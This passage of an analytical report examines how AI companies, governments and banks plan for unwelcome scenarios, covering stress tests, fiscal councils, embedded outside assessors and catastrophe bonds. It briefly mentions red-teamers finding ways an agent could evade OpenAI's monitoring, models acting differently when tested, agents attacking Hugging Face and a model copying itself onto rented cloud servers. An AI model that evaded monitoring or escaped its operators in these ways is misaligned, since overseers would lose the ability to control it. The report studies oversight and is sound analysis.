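Heavy buying can be right even for a company that takes a stall seriously. Suppose that a dollar of computing, bought in advance, earns three dollars if customers want it and nothing if they don't. Buying a dollar too little then loses two dollars of profit, and buying a dollar too much wastes one. Average profit is highest when the company buys up to the point where the chance of having more than it needs is

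2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 67%

A company with honest forecasts would therefore end up with some idle computers two times out of three. If it could cancel surplus computers and recover half their cost, it would waste only 50 cents per surplus dollar, and the chance of having idle computers would rise to 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Idle data centres in 2028 would therefore not prove that companies had deceived themselves in 2026.

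This rule assumes that a company can survive its losses, which may not be true of one with little cash. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei discussed whether Anthropic buys too little computing for a company that expects such rapid progress. He said that if he bought enough for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and only $800 billion came in, the company would go bankrupt. The $200 billion gap is about two and a half times the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its record stock market debut in November.

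Amodei's public forecasts are among the boldest in the industry, but he says he buys less computing power than they would justify, in case growth comes later than he expects. This caution makes commercial sense, and it prepares the company for a stall, the scenario whose costs fall on it most directly.

### Does spending match the stated odds?

Hardly any AI company has published an official probability of disaster, but some people who work at these companies have given estimates. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly with AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction above 10%, according to The Daily Wire. Hubinger's figure is not an official Anthropic estimate.

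Outside experts also give high figures. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and their estimate assumes that people keep working to reduce the risk.

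Suppose one company accounts for a fifth of that risk, or 2.4%. If the catastrophe does $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $2.4 billion. If it instead kills a million people, and each life is valued at about $6.5 million, as Mueller and Stewart's method would have it, the loss is $6.5 trillion and the expected loss is $156 billion. The definition covers both catastrophes, so the right budget can vary enormously even when everyone agrees on the odds.

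The first cost curve in this report gives a rough idea of how much a company would underspend. On that curve, each extra billion dollars cuts the remaining expected loss by about 63%, and here the spending can include prevention as well as preparation. For the larger catastrophe, the best budget for society is ln 156, or about $5 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion. Its own expected loss is $24 billion, so it stops spending at ln 24, or about $3.2 billion. The company saves $1.9 billion, and the public bears an extra $5.5 billion of expected loss.

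If wishful thinking also led the company's leaders to believe that the odds were a fifth of their true value, they would spend about $1.6 billion less.

No frontier company publishes a total budget for prevention that would allow a fair comparison, and the available figures are partial, such as the number of engineers a company has moved. If Hubinger's odds are right, the total may hardly matter. Reducing a 10% chance of extinction by one part in a thousand would save about 800,000 lives on average, so almost any budget would be too small if more money could still reduce the risk.

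Amodei writes that the risks depend on the choices people make and that the right choices can make them "very small". That belief makes it harder for him to justify a small budget for reducing them, because the usual excuse is that the risks are hard to reduce. Anthropic's recent actions fit his stated view, though nobody outside the company can say whether they are large enough.

### Four replies

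#### Competition

Companies often argue that they can't safely slow down alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It argued that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

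The argument can be right. Suppose that extra safety work halves the 2.4% risk from one company but costs it customers, who move to a rival whose models are three times as dangerous as the company's were at first. If a share *f* of its business moves, the total risk from that business is

1.2% × (1 − *f*) + 7.2% × *f*

This is below the original 2.4% only if *f* is less than 20%. Nobody knows what *f* would be, and a company has an incentive to guess high.

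Competition is a better excuse for not stopping than for not preparing, because some preparations wouldn't slow a company down much, such as deciding who can halt a release or drafting a plan to warn banks and power companies about a rogue agent. The events of 2026 also weaken the excuse, since Anthropic delayed a major training run on its own within a year of dropping its promise, and OpenAI paused twice.

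#### Antitrust

Competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law, and an agreed pause could look like such an agreement. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In a statement on its incidents, Anthropic called for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

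The risk is a fair reason for companies not to write a joint plan for a pause without legal advice, but each company can still plan alone for a pause that a government orders or spend more on prevention.

#### Secrecy

Companies may have better plans than they publish. A detailed plan for containing a rogue model could show attackers, or the model, where the defences are weak. A plan for a stall could frighten investors, much as David Cameron feared that a plan for leaving the EU would help the Leave campaign. Companies that need to raise money have more reason to keep such a plan private. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that both companies had announced preliminary filings for stock market listings in June.

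A company can keep the details of a plan secret and still let someone trustworthy check that the plan exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to let outside assessors in, so the excuse of secrecy should become easier to test.

#### Counterexamples

The companies accepted the cost of the pauses, the reassigned engineers and the extra computing partly to avoid a future they feared. Their researchers also talk about that future more openly than people in denial would. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps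 the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Coxon also claimed that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, outsiders should worry more about what companies don't say publicly than about scenarios they haven't imagined. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that two other researchers had left in February, one from OpenAI citing ethical concerns and one from Anthropic partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". Departures can publicise a warning, but they also leave fewer people inside to repeat it when the company next allocates its chips.

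## Does it help to let outsiders choose the scenarios?

If leaders' hopes distort which futures they plan for, people who don't share those hopes can make the forecast, choose the bad scenario to plan for, or look for weaknesses in the plan. Outside assessors at AI companies are a recent example. Governments have already tried all three approaches for budgets, banks and emergencies, and researchers have measured some of the results.

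### Budget forecasts

A finance minister who forecasts strong growth can promise tax cuts and new spending without appearing to borrow more. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated both growth and budget balances, with larger errors during booms and in three-year forecasts. De Rugy, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, puts the average error in budget forecasts at 0.2% of national output at one year, 0.8% at two and 1.5% at three. For a country with an output of $1 trillion, the average three-year error would leave the budget balance $15 billion worse than forecast.

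Some of this optimism looks calculated. Eurozone governments had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of output. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* found that, every year until the crisis of 2010, most governments that had broken the limit forecast that they would soon be back under it. It also found that the rule made the bias worse. Wishful thinking would affect a minister with a 2.9% deficit about as much as one with a 3.1% deficit, but only the second has to promise an improvement. Some of these ministers may have sincerely planned cuts that they never made.

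A fiscal council is a public body, independent of ministers, that writes or checks the government's economic forecasts. Chile set up something similar in 2000. Panels of independent experts estimate the economy's long-run trends, and those estimates determine how much of a deficit counts as temporary. Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, and that surpluses from 2002 to 2007 let the government ease its budget in the recession that followed. Chile was also lucky, since the price of copper, its main export, soared in those years and made cautious forecasts look good.

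Comparisons across countries give similar results. Eurozone governments with an independent body that supplied forecasts were less biased than those without one. Club Troppo's *Independent fiscal councils (probably) improve forecasting and adherence to fiscal rules SHOCK!* (2018) reprints the abstract of a study of councils worldwide, which found "tentative" evidence that councils are associated with more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Caution is warranted because governments choose whether to have a council, and one willing to let experts contradict it in public was probably more careful to begin with.

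Councils usually can't stop a minister from borrowing, but *Fiscal Councils* models how they could still discourage it. Voters find it hard to tell a good budget from a bad one, so even a well-meaning government is tempted to borrow too much. When a council explains the difference, prudence helps a government more at elections. This depends on the public hearing the council's views, and *Improving fiscal performance through fiscal councils* lists open publication among the conditions for success, along with autonomy and credibility.

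Independent forecasters don't have a minister's motive for optimism, but their forecasts can still be wrong. Between 1999 and 2007, governments in 15 European countries forecast their budgets no worse than international organisations did, and the organisations' forecasts also showed some political distortion. Governments know things about their own budgets that outsiders don't, so an outsider who wants to be accurate has a reason to stay close to the official number. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which has written the government's forecasts since 2010, had nothing to gain from good news, but it spent years expecting productivity growth to recover, and cut its forecast sharply in 2017 and again in 2025.

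#### An outside check on an AI company's figure

No major government seems to have an equivalent body with a legal duty to forecast AI progress. The nearest thing is an outside check on one company's account of itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said the speed-up was considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR could read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one private indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

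The difference is tiny, and Anthropic's public statement was true, but it leaned towards the more reassuring reading. An independent forecaster should catch that kind of slant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but it also disagreed with the company about a warning sign, because it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

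### Bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, an outsider picks the scenario and doesn't have to say how likely it is, so a bank's optimism about the economy can't soften it. The failed test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the same purpose, but it was never updated. Supervisors have rewritten the bank scenarios regularly since 2009.

The US Federal Reserve begins by publishing a severe recession scenario, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates. Large banks send it detailed records of their loans and investments. The Fed puts both into its own models and projects each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. It then finds the lowest point that the bank's capital ratio reaches. This is roughly the shareholders' money as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Since 2020 the fall to that point has helped set how much capital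 the bank must hold:

required ratio = 4.5% + (fall in the test + one year's planned dividends)

The fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test plus its planned dividends counts as at least 2.5%, and the largest banks face a surcharge on top. A bank whose ratio falls from 12% to 9% and that plans dividends worth 0.5% must hold 4.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 8%. If it drops below that, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

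#### What the tests changed

The first test, in spring 2009, covered 19 banks. Regulators estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. The Treasury promised to supply whatever the banks couldn't raise privately, so officials could publish bad news without setting off a run. That is a practical answer to the fear that planning for a failure will cause it. The regulators' scenario was too mild on unemployment, though. It assumed an average of 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%.

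According to the Fed, the largest banks' common equity rose from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5% at the end of 2016. The stress tests don't explain all of that increase, because new international rules raised capital requirements in the same years. Studies of lending come closer to isolating the tests' effect. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests*, found that tested banks cut lending, especially to riskier borrowers. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, found that the banks most affected charged small firms more and withdrew from some markets. Smaller banks that don't take the test lent more in their place, so some of the risk moved to them.

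Banks also learned how to take the Fed's stress tests, and a bank that knows what to expect can pass without becoming safer. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter the Fed used as its starting point, then let them fall. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2016) found that the losses projected for each bank in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those projected in 2014.

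#### When the supervisor has a wish

In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test assumed losses on the government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amounts they meant to keep. European governments had just created a fund to stop any member from defaulting, so testing for a default would have cast doubt on their own policy, much as a plan for leaving the EU would have for David Cameron. The supervisors were outsiders to the banks, but they had a stake in whether a government defaulted.

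Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had prepared for a serious event of the wrong kind, as Britain's influenza planners had, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the failure. The bank had bought long-dated bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, but the Fed's severe scenarios in the preceding years had rates near zero, as they usually are in a deep recession. The bank also wasn't due for its first stress test until 2024.

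American banks are gaining influence over the test. Their trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it couldn't lawfully set requirements with secret models. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. A bank whose capital fell 2 points in one test and 4 in the next would hold a buffer based on a 3-point fall. Averaging smooths the requirement but delays half the response to bad news. That October the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting public comment on them and on the scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered the comments.

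The banks have a point, because outsiders can find errors in a model they can read. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets for which it projects low losses, and public comment lets institutions with a stake in mild scenarios argue for them. Governor Michael Barr voted against the October proposal.

#### A stress test for AI

No supervisor tests AI companies against a bad scenario each year and penalizes them for poor results. Such tests would be harder to run than bank stress tests, because a bank's losses can be added up in dollars, while there is no single measure of how well a company would cope with a rogue model. A regulator could still run a narrower test by describing an agent that tries to escape its operators' control and measuring how long the company takes to notice.

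METR and Redwood Research tried something like this at OpenAI in mid-2026. Two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways an agent could evade the company's monitoring and found several, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They also found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Within months, an outsider's scenario had changed what the company did, but OpenAI could have declined the exercise.

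### Disagreement on purpose

An organisation that doesn't want outsiders can appoint an insider to disagree. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, tested this in a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group's choice. The groups could then ask for more information before deciding.

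Groups whose members agreed mostly asked for information that supported their view. A minority that sincerely disagreed reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the group less confident. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, also found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than one playing the part. Everyone knows the devil's advocate doesn't mean it, so nobody has to wonder whether that person might be right. Still, Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that assigned dissent led to better decisions than simply following an expert's recommendation.

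Managers can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but they can choose planners who already disagree. Cameron could have asked one of the cabinet ministers campaigning to leave the EU to write the plan for leaving, though he would have worried about leaks.

#### Pre-mortems and red teams

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the pre-mortem, which doesn't require anyone to volunteer dissent. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then shares them and revises the plan. Stavrova found that people read a forecast as a sign of what the forecaster wants, but people who describe a failure in a pre-mortem don't look disloyal because they are following instructions.

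Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, and others criticised the plan or listed its strengths and weaknesses. The pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That is useful if they were overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the pre-mortem improved the plan. Advocates often claim that the method makes people 30% better at correctly identifying why things go wrong, but this claim goes back to a 1989 study that counted how many reasons people gave, without testing whether the reasons were right.

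A red team goes further and plays the opponent. The evidence for red teams is mostly case histories, and the best known shows that whoever hires a red team can also stop listening to it. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy and sank 16 US warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise the rest of the exercise.

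Baroness Hallett's inquiry into COVID-19 recommended that the UK government bring outside red teams into its emergency planning to challenge evidence and advice before ministers relied on them. It also called for an independent statutory body to advise governments, assess how well they were prepared and recommend improvements. In its January 2025 response, the government welcomed more challenge to its plans but didn't commit to creating the body. Ministers answer to Parliament for emergencies, which is a fair reason for them to keep the final decision. It is a weaker reason to avoid an independent assessment, because the body would only have given advice.

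Red teams at AI companies mostly attack the models, for example by trying to get a chatbot to help with a weapon. A team that attacked the company's own plans would ask questions such as what happens if Congress orders a one-year halt or customers stop paying. AI companies may do this privately, but there is no prominent public example.

### Six desks at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would get employee-like access to its systems. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants somebody independent to see the evidence and publish conclusions. It compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

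OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. The main terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff get laptops, desks and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow, preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff study selected models and training records for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential facts, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
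| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff review selected alignment tests for six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff, decides on extra access and may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Staff look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI agrees the run, the access and the resources; METR sets priorities within them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Staff analyse the inner workings of models | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

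Сизов (2026) reports the Anthropic terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* and adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI's assessors can also explain the limits they work under. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something that Apollo can't establish independently, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to do so.

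Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

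There is a strong case for having outside testers work on the developer's premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, before such a test would have taken place. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

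#### What the public gets to see

A company can keep much of an outside assessor's evidence from the public. METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

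Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The material's sensitivity justifies not publishing it, but is a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private, unless Anthropic expects the committee to leak it. METR's critics mostly have to trust its work, whereas a fiscal council's critics can usually rerun its sums with public data.

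Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doesn't think it is. He points out that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts company staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. He wrote in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. Its promise not to veto reports answers part of his complaint, and METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the warning threshold answers a little more. But METR's authority still depends on Anthropic's consent. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could withdraw partway through.

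### Can any of them make a company plan?

None of the assessors can require a company to plan for a scenario it dislikes. They can look for problems, publish what the company's terms allow and complain to its board. They are therefore more like a fiscal council than the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison, who can legally order a bank to change. A fiscal council gets its influence from publicity, but so far the companies control much of what the assessors can publish.

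The outsiders' assignments also leave out two of the three scenarios that would hurt an AI company most. All five arrangements in the table concern the behaviour of models or the systems for watching them, so they address only a disaster caused by a model, the unwanted scenario that companies already discuss most openly. None of them covers whether the company could survive a compulsory halt or a collapse in demand.

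Members of the US Congress have proposed giving outsiders more power. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms their models cause and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator, but not binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

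The power to block a release would give a regulator leverage like the Fed's over dividends. The regulator could refuse approval until a company had shown how it would contain a rogue model, warn the operators of banks and power grids, and shut its systems down. Blocking releases would be a clumsier way to make the company prepare for a slump, because a slump has little to do with whether any particular model is dangerous. Financial regulators and lenders are better placed to demand that preparation.

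The regulator would also prefer some outcomes to others. A government that wants its companies to win a race with China, or that counts on AI for its economic growth, may prefer mild scenarios for the same reason European supervisors did in 2010. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to publish each scenario along with objections from people who think it too mild, and by letting a body outside the administration choose some of the scenarios.

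## Does it help to commit money and triggers in advance?

Outside assessors can publish bad news, but leaders who dislike it still decide what to do about it. Institutions can also commit to spending or action before anyone knows whether it will be convenient. Meyer and Kunreuther recommend this for householders, who often buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it a few years later. They suggest that insurers sell flood policies lasting three to five years, or include flood cover in home insurance unless the owner opts out. Governments have made similar commitments on a larger scale, and AI companies have written some of their own.

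### A fixed share of disaster spending

In 2018 the US Congress tied spending on mitigation, meaning work that limits the damage from future disasters, to spending on relief. For each major disaster, the president may set aside 6% of the estimated cost of most federal aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025*. At that rate, a year with $20 billion of such aid would provide $1.2 billion for mitigation, so politicians who prefer relief end up funding both. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave out the money through a programme called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC).

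The formula greatly increased spending. GAO's *Disaster Resilience* (2021) reports that FEMA committed more than $11 billion to mitigation from 2010 to 2018, about 88% of it through programmes that pay out only after a disaster. The other programmes averaged roughly $150 million a year. BRIC alone offered about $4.8 billion over its first four years, or $1.2 billion a year, and communities applied for more than three times as much.

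But FEMA was slow to spend it. By late March 2026 it had committed only $1 billion of the $4.6 billion it had awarded in principle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) adds that communities had received $62 million by March 2025. So the government still held most of the money when a new administration decided it didn't want the programme.

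#### Cancellation and lawsuit

In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC. It withdrew its latest call for applications, stopped approving projects it had already selected, and tried to move more than $4 billion back to the fund that pays for relief. Twenty states sued in July. The government replied that it hadn't ended the programme.

The judge disagreed, ruling in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (Stearns, 2025) that FEMA had acted unlawfully because Congress had forbidden it to cut its functions substantially or shift money between grant programmes, and had guaranteed every state some mitigation money each year. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025) barred FEMA from ending BRIC in the states that had sued unless Congress approved.

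Three months later, FEMA still hadn't reopened applications. Stearns (2026), in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, blamed some of the delay on layoffs and a budget freeze, and gave the agency 21 days to act. FEMA published a $1 billion call for applications 19 days later.

The lawsuit saved the programme but not the formula that funds it. The law says the president "is authorized to" set the 6% aside, and according to the Congressional Research Service he has set aside nothing new since March 2025. FEMA can still decide which projects to fund and could replace BRIC with something else. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), who opposed the cancellation, complain that FEMA offered only a fifth of the money available and gave itself the right to cancel grants "in its sole discretion". In November 2026 CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California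 infrastructure projects* reported that FEMA was still behind on approving major protective work.

Officials called BRIC wasteful and wanted states to pay more of the cost. Nothing in the court record suggests that they cancelled it because they thought disasters were unlikely. A formula meant to protect preparedness from wishful thinking also has to withstand ordinary politics. BRIC's money would have been better protected if the president had been required to set it aside and FEMA had committed it faster.

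### Mexico's disaster fund

Mexico set rules in advance for funding repairs after disasters. From the late 1990s its government put money into a fund called Fonden every year, and a later budget law set the minimum for disaster funds at about 0.4% of the federal budget. After a storm, officials compared the rainfall in each municipality with a preset threshold. Municipalities above the threshold could claim money to rebuild roads, schools and water systems.

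The threshold also let economists measure the effect, because little more than luck separates towns just above it from those just below. *Rules for Recovery* (2020), by Alejandro del Valle, Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet, compared these towns, using satellite measurements of their brightness at night to estimate economic activity. Towns that qualified had roughly 2 to 4% more activity in the following year. This is unusually good evidence for a design of this kind, but it comes from towns near the threshold, and the effect could differ after a much worse storm.

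In October 2020 Mexico's Congress voted to abolish 109 public trust funds, including the disaster fund Fonden. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had called the trusts corrupt, and his government said it would pay for disasters from the ordinary budget. When Hurricane Otis wrecked Acapulco in October 2023, the government announced a recovery plan of about 61 billion pesos within a week. So a willing government can move fast without a fund. A small town hit by a lesser storm has more reason to want the fund back, since it no longer has a rule to cite when it asks for aid.

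American states could go to court because Congress hadn't changed the law. Mexican towns had no such case, because their Congress had.

### Bonds with triggers

A government can stop its successors from undoing a commitment by making it with someone else. In a catastrophe bond, investors deposit money and earn interest on it. If a specified event, the trigger, occurs before the bond ends, the government keeps the deposit. Neither side can renegotiate once a disaster is approaching, so both need a trigger that nobody can dispute or manipulate. For hurricanes, the trigger is often the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is only loosely related to the harm the storm does.

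| Instrument | Disaster | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican hurricane bond | Odile, 2014, which badly damaged resorts in Baja California | Nothing |
| Mexican hurricane bond | Patricia, 2015, which had record winds but hit a thinly populated coast | $50 million, half the bond |
| Jamaican hurricane bond | Beryl, 2024 | Nothing |
| Jamaican hurricane bond | Melissa, 2025 | $150 million, the whole bond |
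| World Bank pandemic insurance | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2018–2020 | Nothing |
| World Bank pandemic insurance | COVID-19, 2020 | $196 million |

The World Bank's insurance shows how triggers can block or delay payment. The Ebola outbreak killed about 2,300 people, but the policy did not pay because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and the outbreak stayed almost entirely in one. For COVID-19, the policy could not pay until the outbreak had lasted 12 weeks. By the time it paid, much of the world was in lockdown, and the money came to about $3 million for each of the 64 countries that shared it. The Bank dropped its plans for a second version.

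A looser trigger would have made the bond pay sooner, but investors would have charged more interest for the extra risk. Jamaica handled the problem better by combining the bond with a reserve fund, a credit line and a regional insurance policy, which did pay after Beryl.

### A legal duty to plan

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and keep plans for them. It has helped police, councils and hospitals in each area get to know one another before a crisis by having them meet regularly. But the duty mostly doesn't apply to central government departments, which wrote the influenza strategy and left much of the follow-up to Exercise Cygnus unfinished.

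The duty to plan didn't guarantee good local plans either, since a body could meet it by writing a bad one. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people and left hundreds homeless. The public inquiry into the fire found in 2024 that the council, which had been under the duty for more than a decade, had no effective plan for large numbers of displaced people.

The Act also gives ministers emergency powers. In 2020 they chose to lock the country down under public health law instead, and passed a new Coronavirus Act.

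### From scenarios to a shopping list

Officials who had a duty to plan for AI crises would first need to know what to plan for. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid predicting it. They ask what a government would have to be able to do across many different crises, and their method has five steps:

1. Pick the kinds of crisis. They chose loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks.
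2. Vary three yes-or-no features within each kind. For cyberattacks these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. That gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and the planners write a scenario for each, choosing the more severe where several fit.
3. List what a government might do as pairs of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing hardware". The full list has 65 pairs, which they call capabilities.
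4. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether the crisis calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effect and its side effects from 1 to 3.
5. Choose a rule for what to buy first, such as whatever helps in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or whatever has no substitute.

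Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners don't have to agree on how likely this is to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to act.

The 13 capabilities in the pilot include mobilising institutions, acting jointly with other countries, and containing hardware, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. Mobilising institutions and joint action ranked highest under most of the buying rules. If that result holds, a government could start on them before deciding how much risk it will accept. But they are rarely decisive. Under a rule that counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

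The team rated the gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Four capabilities, all forms of containment, were needed only in scenarios that threatened humanity's survival, so few capabilities would have to be prepared solely for the worst case.

Mengesha and colleagues list capabilities but deliberately leave out triggers, so a government could accept the whole list and still put off paying for it.

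### Triggers for officials

Sarma and colleagues propose triggers that should each make officials revisit any plan that assumes AGI is far away. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard for outsiders to observe, since even METR needed access inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there.

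They advise against automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People struggle to define a threshold in advance and then argue about whether a model has crossed it, as METR and Anthropic did in 2026. The warning is fair, but a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore, as the main conclusion of Cygnus was.

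A sensible compromise is to make reporting automatic and leave the response to judgement. For a hypothetical government-run AGI project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that technical staff report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. The threshold for reporting should be well below the one for pausing, to leave time to act. One precedent is CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

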